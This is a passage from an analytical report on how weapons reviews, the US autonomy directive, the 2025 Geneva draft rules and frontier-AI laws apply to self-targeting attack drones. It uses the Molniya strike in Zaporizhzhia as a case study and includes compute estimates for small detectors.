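A traditional review mostly leaves out the rules for particular attacks, which require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, refrain from attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm, and take all feasible precautions. Reviewers can leave the commander to apply these rules, since the commander knows the situation on the day. This works less well when a drone selects the target, because the commander must decide before anyone knows which vehicle the drone will attack.

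In Articles of War's *AWS Legal Review Series* (2024), published by a law institute at the US military academy at West Point, Damian Copeland, a colonel and lawyer in the Australian Defence Force, proposes adding a "functional" step to legal weapons reviews. Reviewers would check whether the software can lawfully perform each task it takes over in the expected settings. For a drone that hunts trucks, the task is choosing a vehicle, and the main rule is that the vehicle must be a military target. The reviewers would decide what standard of performance the rule requires, describe the roads and seasons the drone will operate in, and obtain its error rates there. Tests would use realistic scenarios that vary the terrain, weather and tactical situation. The reviewers would then decide how much human control the drone needs and who is responsible for its use.

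Copeland's approach focuses the legal review on the source of the risk. It may also show that a drone can lawfully choose targets in one place but not in another, which is more useful to a commander than a single verdict for all locations. In early 2024, Australia planned to test the approach over the next 12 to 24 months.

One objection is that reviewers can't determine months ahead whether an attack will be proportionate, because that depends on how much the target matters and who is nearby at the time. Copeland doesn't claim that they can do this for every attack, but his method requires a standard of compliance for each task and leaves states to choose it. A state could follow every step conscientiously and still choose too low a standard.

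Lawyers also disagree about whether software can take over these duties. In his analysis of the reported test near Chasiv Yar, Sari argues that if operators knew that no civilians were in the area, the drones didn't need to tell soldiers from civilians, because the operators had already done so. But the drones would still have had to recognize that a soldier was wounded or surrendering. If they couldn't, their use broke the duty to verify targets. It may also have broken the ban on fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, even if no soldier tried to surrender.

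The ICRC holds that only people can make these legal judgments, and that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon must make sure in advance that every strike it might carry out would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. On Sari's reading, better software could make more attacks lawful, while the ICRC would rely on tighter limits. The difference matters little for today's small models, because a detector that labels people only as "person" can't recognize surrender, and either approach would count heavily against letting it select people as targets.

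### Is an unexplained model indiscriminate by nature?

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, goes further than Buchan on opaque systems. The ICRC argues that if a weapon's design prevents users from understanding, predicting or explaining its output, using it amounts to "blind firing." It considers such a weapon indiscriminate by nature and unlawful under any conditions. The ICRC is especially worried about models that continue to learn after launch.

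The ICRC is wrong to treat understanding, prediction and explanation almost as one thing. Testers can often predict how frequently a detector will mistake vans for trucks on a certain kind of road, even though nobody can explain the individual mistakes. The concern about learning after launch also doesn't apply to most small models on attack drones, which probably stay fixed during a flight because training a model takes much more computing than running it. However, the ICRC's argument is convincing for a drone sent into untested conditions, because the people who send it don't know what it will attack.

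Under another ICRC standard, which is easier to apply, an attack is indiscriminate if people activate a weapon against a type of military vehicle when they could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes. Testers can gather evidence on whether civilian vehicles would trigger strikes by flying the drone over civilian traffic.

The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It contrasts these with utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, which look like the trucks that civilians use to flee. This limit would be a considerable military disadvantage, because armies move many of their supplies in ordinary trucks. A truck carrying shells is a lawful target, but a person would have to choose it. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law, and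 it doesn't think that reviews alone can resolve the disagreement.

### When does an update make a weapon new?

Article 36 applies to new weapons, and a modified weapon can count as new. Buchan would require another review only after a material change. Making a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel wouldn't qualify, but enabling purely defensive software to attack an enemy's network would. He rejects the idea, which Australia's guide supports, that reviews should continue throughout a weapon's life. Britain calls more broadly for a further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability.

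Some updates to a drone are easy to classify. A new propeller doesn't need legal review, but adding "bus" to the target profile obviously does. Removing the pilot from target selection is also a material change, even if the airframe and the explosive stay the same. Ronald Alcala notes in Articles of War's *Ukraine Symposium* that a state may also have to review weapons that soldiers modify in the field.

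Routine retraining is a harder case. Suppose a company retrains its detector on new footage with the same list of labels. The drone's function is formally unchanged, but the update can add mistakes about civilian vehicles even if the overall error rate falls. Under the ICRC's test, a state must repeat the review if a change in how the system works affects its selection of targets. Read strictly, that would require a new review after nearly every retraining. Buchan's test avoids this burden, but nobody can tell whether a retrained model has changed materially until they test it.

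A full review of every version would be unworkable in Ukraine. With an update every two weeks, reviewers would face 26 versions a year, and if each review took six weeks, three newer versions would be out by the time they finished. It would be better to approve limits for later updates along with the first version. For instance, the approval could remain valid as long as each update makes no more mistakes about civilian vehicles on hidden images, either overall or in any important group, such as vans at night. Engineers could check that in an afternoon and call the lawyers only when an update fails. The reviewers would still have to review the drone again when it gets a new kind of target or a new area, or when combat reports reveal a mistake that did not appear on the hidden images. This resembles the last stage of Copeland's approach, in which the state monitors a weapon's legality during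 its use.

### What the developer knows

Reviewers can't do any of this without the developer's help. The company knows which pictures it trained on, which labels it merged and which failures it saw in testing. But Article 36 binds states, not companies. Sari and Evans (2026) point out in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that it doesn't apply when a company develops a weapon independently of government. Private investors now fund much of this work, including the HX-2 strike drone from the German company Helsing. The legal review may therefore begin only when a state considers buying a finished product. If the reviewers find a serious problem then, the state has to pay for a redesign, do without the weapon or risk breaking the law.

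Sari and Evans want Britain's defense ministry to tell companies early what the law requires. They found that the section on ethics and law in JSP 936, the ministry's directive on military AI, has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and only three on law. The directive's passages on assurance don't mention legal matters. The tests it requires could still supply much of what a reviewer needs, but engineers may collect the wrong data if no lawyer has told them which mistakes matter legally.

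The purchase contract is the obvious place to fix this. A state could refuse to buy a drone without its test results, a description of its training data and a record of every version. Companies may object that these are trade secrets, and a country that urgently needs drones is in a weak position to insist.

### How four states review drones

There is very little public evidence that states review fast-changing drones this way. Ukraine has the legal framework. It told the United Nations in 2026 that it ratified Additional Protocol I in 1989 and that a 2017 defense ministry order explains how its forces should apply the law of war. Two of the ministry's lawyers wrote in Articles of War's *Ukraine Symposium* (2025) that the ministry's voluntary report on this law covers the legal review of new weapons. Their article doesn't describe the review procedure or mention a review of any particular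 drone.

Codification places a drone in a catalog, but it doesn't show that a lawyer has examined how the drone selects targets. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Codification of new models of unmanned aerial systems* assigns this work to a department that supports weapons through their life cycle. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* cites Kateryna Bondar of CSIS as saying that Ukraine had only a white paper on military AI, with no legal force. Article 36 still requires a review, whether or not a country has a special law on AI.

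Buchan's survey of state practice mentions no Russian review. Russia may conduct reviews in secret, and the Molniya should have given it several occasions to do so, since the drone now exists in versions with a human pilot, a fiber-optic cable and self-targeting software. Israel and the United States do review weapons, but Buchan describes only their general positions, not how either handled a particular attack drone or an update to its model. This doesn't prove that the four states skip such reviews, but it means that nobody outside their governments can use the existence of a review as evidence that a drone is safe.

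### A review of the Zaporizhzhia drone

The legality of the Molniya that exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia depends separately on the weapon, the target profile and the attack on July 6.

| Question | What it concerns | Answer from published accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Does a treaty ban this kind of weapon? | The weapon | Apparently not |
| Does it cause unnecessary suffering? | The weapon | Nothing suggests so |
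| Can people direct it at a chosen target? | The weapon in its normal use | Unknown without navigation tests |
| Are propane tanks military targets? | The target profile | Usually not |
| Was this station a military target that day? | The single attack | Nothing suggests so |
| Would the civilian harm be excessive, and what precautions were feasible? | The single attack | Relevant only if the station was a lawful target |

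Apart from its navigation, the weapon raises few legal problems. A treaty bans weapons that injure mainly with fragments that X-rays can't detect, but it probably doesn't cover a plywood drone with an ordinary explosive charge.

A reviewer would then want to know how often the drone reaches the right place in a city. One crash into a wall doesn't make a weapon indiscriminate, since missiles with human operators also go astray. But the rate matters, especially because Russia launches these drones in groups. If each drone had a 10% chance of exploding short of its target, a group of six would have a 47% chance of at least one doing so. The reviewer might approve the drone for open country and forbid its use over built-up areas until the navigation improved. The drone would need a review even while experimental, because Article 36 applies during development.

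The target profile is much harder to defend. An object becomes a military target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If there is doubt, the protocol presumes that an object normally used by civilians is civilian. A gas station could lose that protection by supplying an army, but the case for targeting its propane tanks would still be weak because most military vehicles run on diesel. The profile "propane tank" might be lawful inside a military fuel depot that contained nothing else. A reviewer therefore has to judge the profile and the permitted area together.

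A reviewer could not have judged months earlier whether this single attack was legal, because that depends on what the people who sent the drone knew about the gas station. If the station was purely civilian, deliberately attacking it was unlawful, with no need to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. If it was supplying Russia's enemy, the attackers still had to estimate how many people would be at the pumps and consider another time or weapon.

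Sari and Evans explain that labeling an object is a factual determination, while deciding that it is a military target is a legal one. The software seems to have made only the factual determination in the strike that Semafor reported in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), although analysts quoted in the article said that such strikes leave machines to interpret the laws of war. The software only had to find the propane tanks. People had already decided to attack them and had plenty of time to check whether that was lawful. A drone that searches a road for trucks gives its commander less to check, because nobody knows beforehand which truck it will find.

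### If the state intended the target

Because reviewers judge expected use rather than misuse, they could easily approve a drone that someone later uses against civilians. If Russian reviewers had been told only that the Molniya would attack fuel tanks at military depots, they might have found nothing wrong with it. They could have learned more from the training data. If the pictures showed propane tanks beside gas pumps, attacks on gas stations were part of the expected use, and a competent reviewer should have objected.

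The objection would have mattered only if the reviewer's superiors had been willing to listen. Reviewers normally work for the government that wants the weapon, and Article 36 does not provide for an outside inspector. A government that has decided to attack gas stations can ignore the reviewer's advice, lie about the targets or never ask for a review.

Later attacks suggest that the problem goes beyond one experimental drone. ZMINA's *Russian strike on petrol station in Ukraine’s Dnipropetrovsk Oblast kills three* (2026), from a Ukrainian human rights organization, reports that a drone attack on another gas station in Zaporizhzhia injured three people on August 3. The later strike in Dnipropetrovsk Oblast killed three people, including an eight-year-old boy. Ukrnafta, which owns the Dnipropetrovsk station, said the drone was jet-powered and called the attack deliberate. These accounts are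 Ukrainian and include no claim that software chose the targets. But if Russia also attacks gas stations with other kinds of drones, a legal restriction on the Molniya's detector would have protected few of the people who use those stations.

A review could still matter in a later prosecution. If an official had warned in writing that the target profile covered civilian property, prosecutors could use the warning as evidence that the people who approved the attacks knew this. They would first have to obtain the review file from the Russian government.

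## What must states do before fielding these weapons?

Besides the legal review that Article 36 requires, states mostly set their own rules for fielding autonomous weapons. The United States has a detailed public policy that requires realistic testing and, for most weapons that select their own targets, approval from senior officials. But the policy sets no maximum error rate, and one official can waive the approval. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to spend two more years drafting international rules, without deciding whether the rules will be binding.

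### What the US directive requires

The US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, called the 2023 revision the first major update.

The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Congressional Research Service notes that this judgment doesn't require manual control of the weapon. The US government deliberately keeps "appropriate" flexible, so a commander who draws a square on a map and chooses a target profile might satisfy the requirement without seeing the target.

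The directive distinguishes weapons largely by who selects the target. It counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and attack targets itself, even if a person can step in and stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive doesn't apply to mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers manually, such as wire-guided ones. It therefore probably doesn't cover an attack drone that a pilot steers through a fiber-optic cable until impact.

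Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons both need realistic tests that provide "sufficient confidence" that they work against an adaptive enemy and stay within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those limits has to end the attack or get more input from its operator. A drone that has lost its link can't get that input, so it would have to end the attack.

The directive doesn't set a number for "sufficient confidence," so one program could accept 59 test flights without a failure, another could demand 2,995, and both could plausibly claim to comply. The goal is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives." Accepting some risk is sensible, because a drone that never attacks is useless, but somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. Under the directive, the under secretary for research and engineering must make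 minimum thresholds of risk and reliability a research priority, which suggests that the department didn't have them in 2023.

### Who has to approve a weapon

In the United States, most weapons that select their own targets need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. If the Defense Department buys a drone that a company has already developed, the drone may need approval only before fielding.

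Before development, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that the program has a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check the test results, the final legal review and the training. They also check that someone will monitor for changes in the weapon's surroundings, input data and use that could make it fail. This check is very important for small models, which often fail because of such changes.

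Some weapons that select their own targets are exempt. The main exemption covers weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones, as long as an operator supervises them and they attack only equipment. An interceptor such as Merops would often qualify. In November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued guidance meant to speed up the purchase and fielding of weapons against drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). A House defense bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons that protect against small drones.

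None of the exemptions covers a weapon that selects people as targets, so it needs senior approval unless the deputy secretary of defense waives the requirement because of an urgent military need. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress must now receive notice of any waiver and, through 2029, a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

The public learns much less about these reviews. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it couldn't comment on the review of any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" in 2026. Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies for these weapons, but called it an inadequate response to their ethical, legal and security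 risks.

### Two drones with the same software

Suppose the Pentagon wants to field two drones with the same airframe, explosive, detector and tracker. With the first, a lock-on drone, a pilot picks a truck and the software follows it. With the second, a hunter drone, people draw a square on a map and the software picks a truck inside it.

| Requirement under the 2023 directive | Lock-on drone | Hunter drone |
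|---|---|---|
| Category | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
| Realistic testing | Yes | Yes |
| Legal review | Yes | Yes |
| Written record of why it is exempt from senior review | Yes | No |
| Senior approval before formal development | No | Yes |
| Senior approval before fielding | No | Yes |
| New senior approval after a substantial change | Only if it gains an autonomous mode | Yes |

The extra approvals make sense because nobody looks at the hunter drone's target before the attack. But the lock-on drone can also hit something nobody chose. If its tracker jumps from the truck to a bus, the drone still counts as semi-autonomous, because the definition depends on what the weapon is intended to do. Lock-on drones could even do more total harm. If they hit the wrong vehicle on 1% of 10,000 flights, they hit 100 wrong vehicles, while hunter drones that do so on 5% of 100 flights hit five. Ordinary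 testing has to catch the lock-on drone's targeting errors, since the directive doesn't require senior officials to review that drone.

The two drones could also be one drone with two modes, like the Bumblebee. If the Pentagon intends to use both modes, the drone needs senior approval even if crews usually fly it themselves. Commanders also need that approval before they modify a semi-autonomous weapon to select its own targets.

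It is less clear whether a drone needs senior review when it has an ability that the military doesn't plan to use. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether it attacks. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it *can* do, but exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if they have no mode in which they are *intended* to act autonomously. Program officials who want to avoid that review could rely on the word "intended".

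The directive also leaves much of the initial classification to the people who want the weapon. A working group with lawyers and testers can advise on whether a weapon needs senior approval, but only when a military service or defense agency asks it to. I think an independent check would be worth the small delay, because a weapon wrongly classified as exempt would skip both approvals.

### How specific is a "specific target group"?

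A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. A general type of target, such as any tank of a certain model, doesn't count.

Just Security describes a case that falls between the two. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive, which raises the question of whether the drones may search for them one by one. At 30 kilometers an hour, each tank could be up to 10 kilometers from where the scouts saw it, within an area of about 314 square kilometers. A small detector's output doesn't show whether a tank belonged to the original formation, so the drones would have to recognize tanks by type, which is hunting even if the order called it something else.

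The directive also defines semi-autonomous weapons loosely. It includes some weapons that lock on after launch if soldiers' tactics "maximize the probability" that only the chosen targets are in view when the sensor switches on. This works well for a missile aimed at ships on an otherwise empty sea, but on a busy road even the best tactics can leave that probability low. Requiring a minimum probability would help, and testers could measure the actual probability with flights over real traffic.

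Just Security would keep the directive's basic definitions and clarify cases like these. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls for a wider definition that also covers the software directing a force, if that software can select targets and order attacks without a person. CSIS argues that under the present definition, officials will examine the drone while the decision to kill moves into a command system. This is a good reason to regulate command software, but a wider definition wouldn't clarify the boundary around the hunter drone, because a drone that has lost its link makes its last choices with its own detector.

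### When retraining requires new tests

After a weapon's first operational tests, any change must undergo "appropriate" testing to check that it hasn't weakened critical safety features. The Congressional Research Service says this includes changes caused by machine learning. Testers are supposed to use automated tools and simulation whenever feasible, and to look for new ways the system can operate. Major changes may require new operational tests of the whole weapon.

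A weapon needs new senior approval only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Routine retraining of the hunter drone's detector might not require new approval, even if the retrained detector makes new mistakes about civilian vans. That depends on whether a network with the same design but new parameters counts as a different algorithm, which the directive doesn't settle.

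The directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the software with new data. Quick reprogramming helps them correct a dangerous mistake, but each correction creates another version to test. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation largely decides how much retesting to require. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the administration proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. Without enough staff, the office could not apply even a good retesting rule. Meanwhile, CSIS reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys drones and other autonomous systems, started in late 2025 with $225 million, and that its budget request for fiscal 2027 was roughly $54 billion, or 240 times as much.

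### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, orders the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum aims to speed up the military's use of AI by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," but it also requires military AI to be reliable, robust and controllable. Controllable means that people can monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which they can't do when a drone is jammed. The revised directive could accept limits set before launch as a substitute or require a working link when the weapon selects its target, and this choice would affect small drones more than almost anything else in the revision.

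A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, sent Hegseth six questions. Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops, and how it would protect civilians in countries that host US forces. He also asked whether those countries had been briefed on such weapons, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had its own staff for preventing and investigating civilian harm. His least obvious concern was that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing an ally's civilians, so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. This is plausible, because an enemy who has studied a detector may be able to predict its mistakes. Gallego asked for answers by June 26, but had received none when he spoke to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, the week after sending the letter.

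In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official replied to such worries that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The 2023 directive doesn't require this, though it may describe past practice. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less worried than Gallego because he expected the military to insist on reliable weapons for its own sake. He also thought it would be useful for Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force. His argument about reliability is weaker for mistakes the military never learns about, such as destroying the wrong vehicle far behind the front.

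The deadline passed on September 3, and no revised directive seems to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued the new version without announcing it. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex. By law, the defense secretary must tell Congress's defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, so lawmakers may know more than the public does.

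Meanwhile, the Pentagon plans for a new command for drones and other autonomous systems to start operating by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### What the Senate committee wants to add

On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would write the directive's review process into law. According to Liang, the bill would also require these weapons to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. The weapons would have to give operators adequate monitoring data and record how they select targets. The Pentagon would have to track failures, unintended behavior and near misses in a central repository.

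A repository of near misses would be especially useful, because a drone that turns toward a bus and then away again leaves no physical evidence for investigators. However, a one-way drone whose link is jammed could meet few of these requirements, because nobody can supervise it and its records are usually lost. Read strictly, the bill would restrict the hunter drone to places where its link works. The committee probably didn't intend that, since it also urged the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The bill needs an explicit rule for drones that lose their link.

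The House committee's version is shorter and tells the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but leaves it more of the details to decide. The case for this is that technology changes quickly. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a new policy could be out of date within six months. But an administration can easily rewrite the directive, as the June order showed, while a law would keep some minimum requirements in place. Congress had not passed the final bill by early December.

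An earlier law, the fiscal 2026 defense act, may also help. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses.

### Rules in Ukraine, Russia, China, Israel and Britain

Analysts found that Ukraine had no formal definition of autonomous weapons, which makes it hard to attach extra requirements to them or to interpret the existing rules. For example, Ukraine reportedly prohibits AI in the last stage of an attack. Taken literally, that would forbid terminal guidance, which Ukraine buys by the tens of thousands. The rule probably means that software may not make the decision to attack, but a manufacturer can't be sure exactly what it forbids. Adopting a definition like the Pentagon's would be an easy improvement even during the war, because officials could use it to identify which drones need closer attention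 without delaying the rest.

Little is public about how Russia, China or Israel approves a particular self-targeting drone. Russia is a party to the protocol that contains Article 36, so CSIS is too broad in describing it as free of the ethical and regulatory limits that apply in the West. It is harder to say whether Article 36 has any effect on the Molniya or the V2U.

In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China proposed that states ban lethal weapons that nobody can stop once they start, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways people don't expect. If the ban applies only to weapons with all of these features, it would cover hardly any small drones, because their models usually don't change in flight. Israel has fielded the radar-hunting Harpy, which selects its own targets, but that doesn't show what Israel would require of a camera-guided drone.

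Britain has published more, including JSP 936, which applies to military AI generally, so its testing requirements would cover the lock-on drone as well as the hunter. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes JSP 936's standard as "appropriate human oversight," while related British doctrine refers to "meaningful human control." Neither phrase makes clear whether a person has to see the target. Britain's requirement that developers describe the operating conditions in advance is more useful because testers can check it.

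### The draft rules in Geneva

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. States have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014. A group of government experts (GGE on LAWS) has drafted possible rules. *Rolling text* (2025) records the wording the group had provisionally agreed on by December 18, 2025, though later drafts may differ.

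The draft covers any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks, even if a person set the parameters for its targets. It therefore covers the hunter drone but probably not the lock-on drone.

The draft prohibits using autonomous weapons if people can't anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires "in the circumstances of their use." A drone could therefore be acceptable on an empty track at the front but prohibited over a highway. The draft doesn't specify an error rate or standard of proof.

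The draft's provisions on testing are weaker. States "should" test and evaluate these weapons, including with realistic simulations, so that people understand what the weapons can do and where they fail. They should also review changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies or selects targets. The draft doesn't specify how many tests to run or who should check the results, and a state could claim to comply even if its simulator left out rain.

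The draft recommends that a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. This would stop a drone from enlarging its own search area. It is less clear whether the rule would stop a detector from learning in flight to classify vans as trucks, because the target profile would still be "truck."

Other recommended measures include limits on area, duration, target types and number of attacks, and a way to deactivate or destroy the weapon. States would also have to maintain effective ways to investigate incidents that may have broken the law of war. These measures are sensible, but nearly all the technical ones are recommendations, and the firmest prohibitions largely repeat existing law.

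### The Red Cross proposals

The Red Cross wants binding rules that go further. The rules would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict and those aimed at people. They would let other autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, within limits on area, time and scale.

| Target profile | Red Cross proposals | Geneva draft of December 2025 | US directive of 2023 |
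|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | Allowed within limits | Allowed within limits | Allowed with senior approval |
| Ordinary truck carrying shells | Banned | Allowed if it is a military target | Allowed with senior approval |
| Soldier | Banned | Unclear | Allowed with senior approval |
| Propane tank at a civilian gas station | Banned | Banned | Banned by the law of war |

The Geneva draft is unclear about whether these weapons may attack soldiers. It recommends restricting them to "military objects," which would seem to exclude people, but it doesn't ban attacks on soldiers.

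A ban on targeting people has a practical argument for it as well as a moral one, because today's small detectors can't recognize surrender. The reported mission near Chasiv Yar would clearly have violated the ban. The main objection is military, because enemy soldiers are usually lawful targets and an army short of people may want drones to stop infantry where jamming prevents remote piloting. It could still use drones piloted through fiber-optic cables, but these need a pilot for each attack.

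The ban would not protect people inside vehicles, so the restriction to targets that are military by nature would probably save more civilians far behind the front than the ban would. It would also constrain armies more. I expect states that hunt supply convoys with drones to resist it more than any other restriction, because it would limit something they already do.

### The November 2026 decision

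The convention's 128 member states met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the draft. They work by consensus, so a few opponents can block a decision. According to Jurist, a legal news site, opposition from the United States, Russia and other major military powers prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. On November 21 the conference instead told the expert group to continue developing an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after it is drafted.

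The United States favored voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons, and cited an earlier paper in which it had called for the talks to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty, counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. Most participating governments maintained that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated decisions about targets.

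Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for a treaty, and Stop Killer Robots called the resulting mandate diluted. The experts now have a deadline and a text to work from, but a state that opposes a treaty can block it again in 2028.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty in another forum that does not require consensus, as states did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Russia and the United States could refuse to join. The treaty might still influence manufacturers and buyers in the countries that joined, and would give those countries a common standard for their own drones.

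Russia is right that existing law already forbids deliberate attacks on civilian gas stations, so the strike in Zaporizhzhia is a poor argument for a new treaty. The hunter drone on a highway is a better argument, because its commander may intend to destroy only military trucks, and neither existing law nor the Geneva draft specifies how many civilian vans the detector may mistake for them.

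## Do safety rules for frontier AI reach these weapons?

Safety laws for frontier AI don't cover the small models in today's attack drones. California's and New York's laws exclude them because they are small and narrow. The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems used only for military purposes, whatever their size. Suppliers' terms of use and export controls could cover more, but they depend on a supplier who can cut off the user or trace the sale. Nobody can cut off a developer who has already downloaded an open-source detector, and a Jetson module is hard to trace after a few resales.

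One example can test all of these rules. Suppose a company trains YOLOv8m, a mid-sized detector with 25.9 million parameters, to recognize military trucks, and sells it for use in a hunter drone that chooses its own target truck within a square on a map. The company has offices in Berlin, San Francisco and New York, so its location doesn't exempt it from any of these rules.

### The computation behind a small detector

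Laws on frontier AI mostly use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a model needs special safety measures. Training computation is a rough guide to how capable a general-purpose model will be, and developers can estimate it before training starts.

For a detector, it depends on the cost of processing one image, the number of training images and the number of passes through them. According to Ultralytics, YOLOv8m needs 78.9 billion operations for a 640-pixel image. Training costs about three times as much, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust every parameter, which takes about twice as many operations as processing the image. The COCO collection has about 118,000 training images. With 500 passes through them, the total is

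78.9 billion × 3 × 118,000 × 500 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The threshold for presuming this is currently 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives a lower figure, 10²³, to help identify general-purpose models. California and New York both use 10²⁶.

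| Threshold | Operations | How far below it the detector falls |
|---|---|---|
| EU, sign of a general-purpose model | 10²³ | about 7,000 times |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | about 700,000 times |
| California and New York, frontier model | 10²⁶ | about 7 million times |

The figure of 500 passes fits YOLOv8 but not the latest generation. Ultralytics' *YOLO26 Training Recipe* describes 150 passes through a larger collection, Objects365, then further training on COCO. If Objects365 contributes about 600,000 images, the first stage alone takes about 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations at the same compute per image. Errors of this size hardly matter, because even if all four numbers in the YOLOv8m calculation were ten times too low, the total would still be about 70 times below 10²⁵.

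These laws also count later training, but a company that repeated the whole process every two weeks would still need more than 27,000 years to reach 10²⁵.

A single graphics card that sustains 20 trillion operations a second could train the detector in about eight days, but would need almost 16,000 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Regulators might notice the data centers that frontier training requires, but they have very little chance of noticing one graphics card in a workshop.

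### The European Union's two exclusions

Even if the EU cut its 10²⁵ threshold a millionfold, which would put the truck detector above it, the detector would still fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models. These rules apply only to a model that "displays significant generality" and can perform many distinct tasks, according to Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a copy of the Act as amended to July 2026. In *General-purpose AI models*, the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, contrasts these models with specialized ones, such as a model that only finds faulty components on a production line. A truck detector is just as specialized.

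The AI Act also has rules for high-risk systems. These rules have no compute threshold, so they can cover a small detector that serves as a safety component in a civilian machine. The hunter drone is excluded by its purpose, because the Act doesn't apply to AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes." *Recital 24* explains this exclusion by citing the member states' responsibility for national security, and it calls public international law the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force.

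The same software can therefore have a different legal status depending on its use. If the company sells its detector both to armies and to road authorities that count traffic, the Act covers the product, and the company has to meet whatever rules apply to the civilian use. If an army buys a purely civilian detector and puts it on an attack drone, the Act does not cover the army's use. If police later use a military version to follow cars, the Act applies, and the police have to make sure the system complies.

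National security and public security are hard to separate in practice, according to Verfassungsblog, a legal commentary site. A drone that patrols a border might serve both.

To cover the hunter drone, EU lawmakers would have to delete the Act's military exclusion and add weapons to its lists of high-risk products and uses.

### California and New York

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California law as enacted. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations." A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The truck detector was trained with millions of times less computing power than the threshold, and it is almost certainly too specialized to count as a foundation model.

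California's lawmakers deliberately excluded smaller models, a change to the bill listed in a State Assembly analysis. The law's stated aims include "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier." The law also says that smaller companies' foundation models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation, but this warning doesn't cover specialized detectors.

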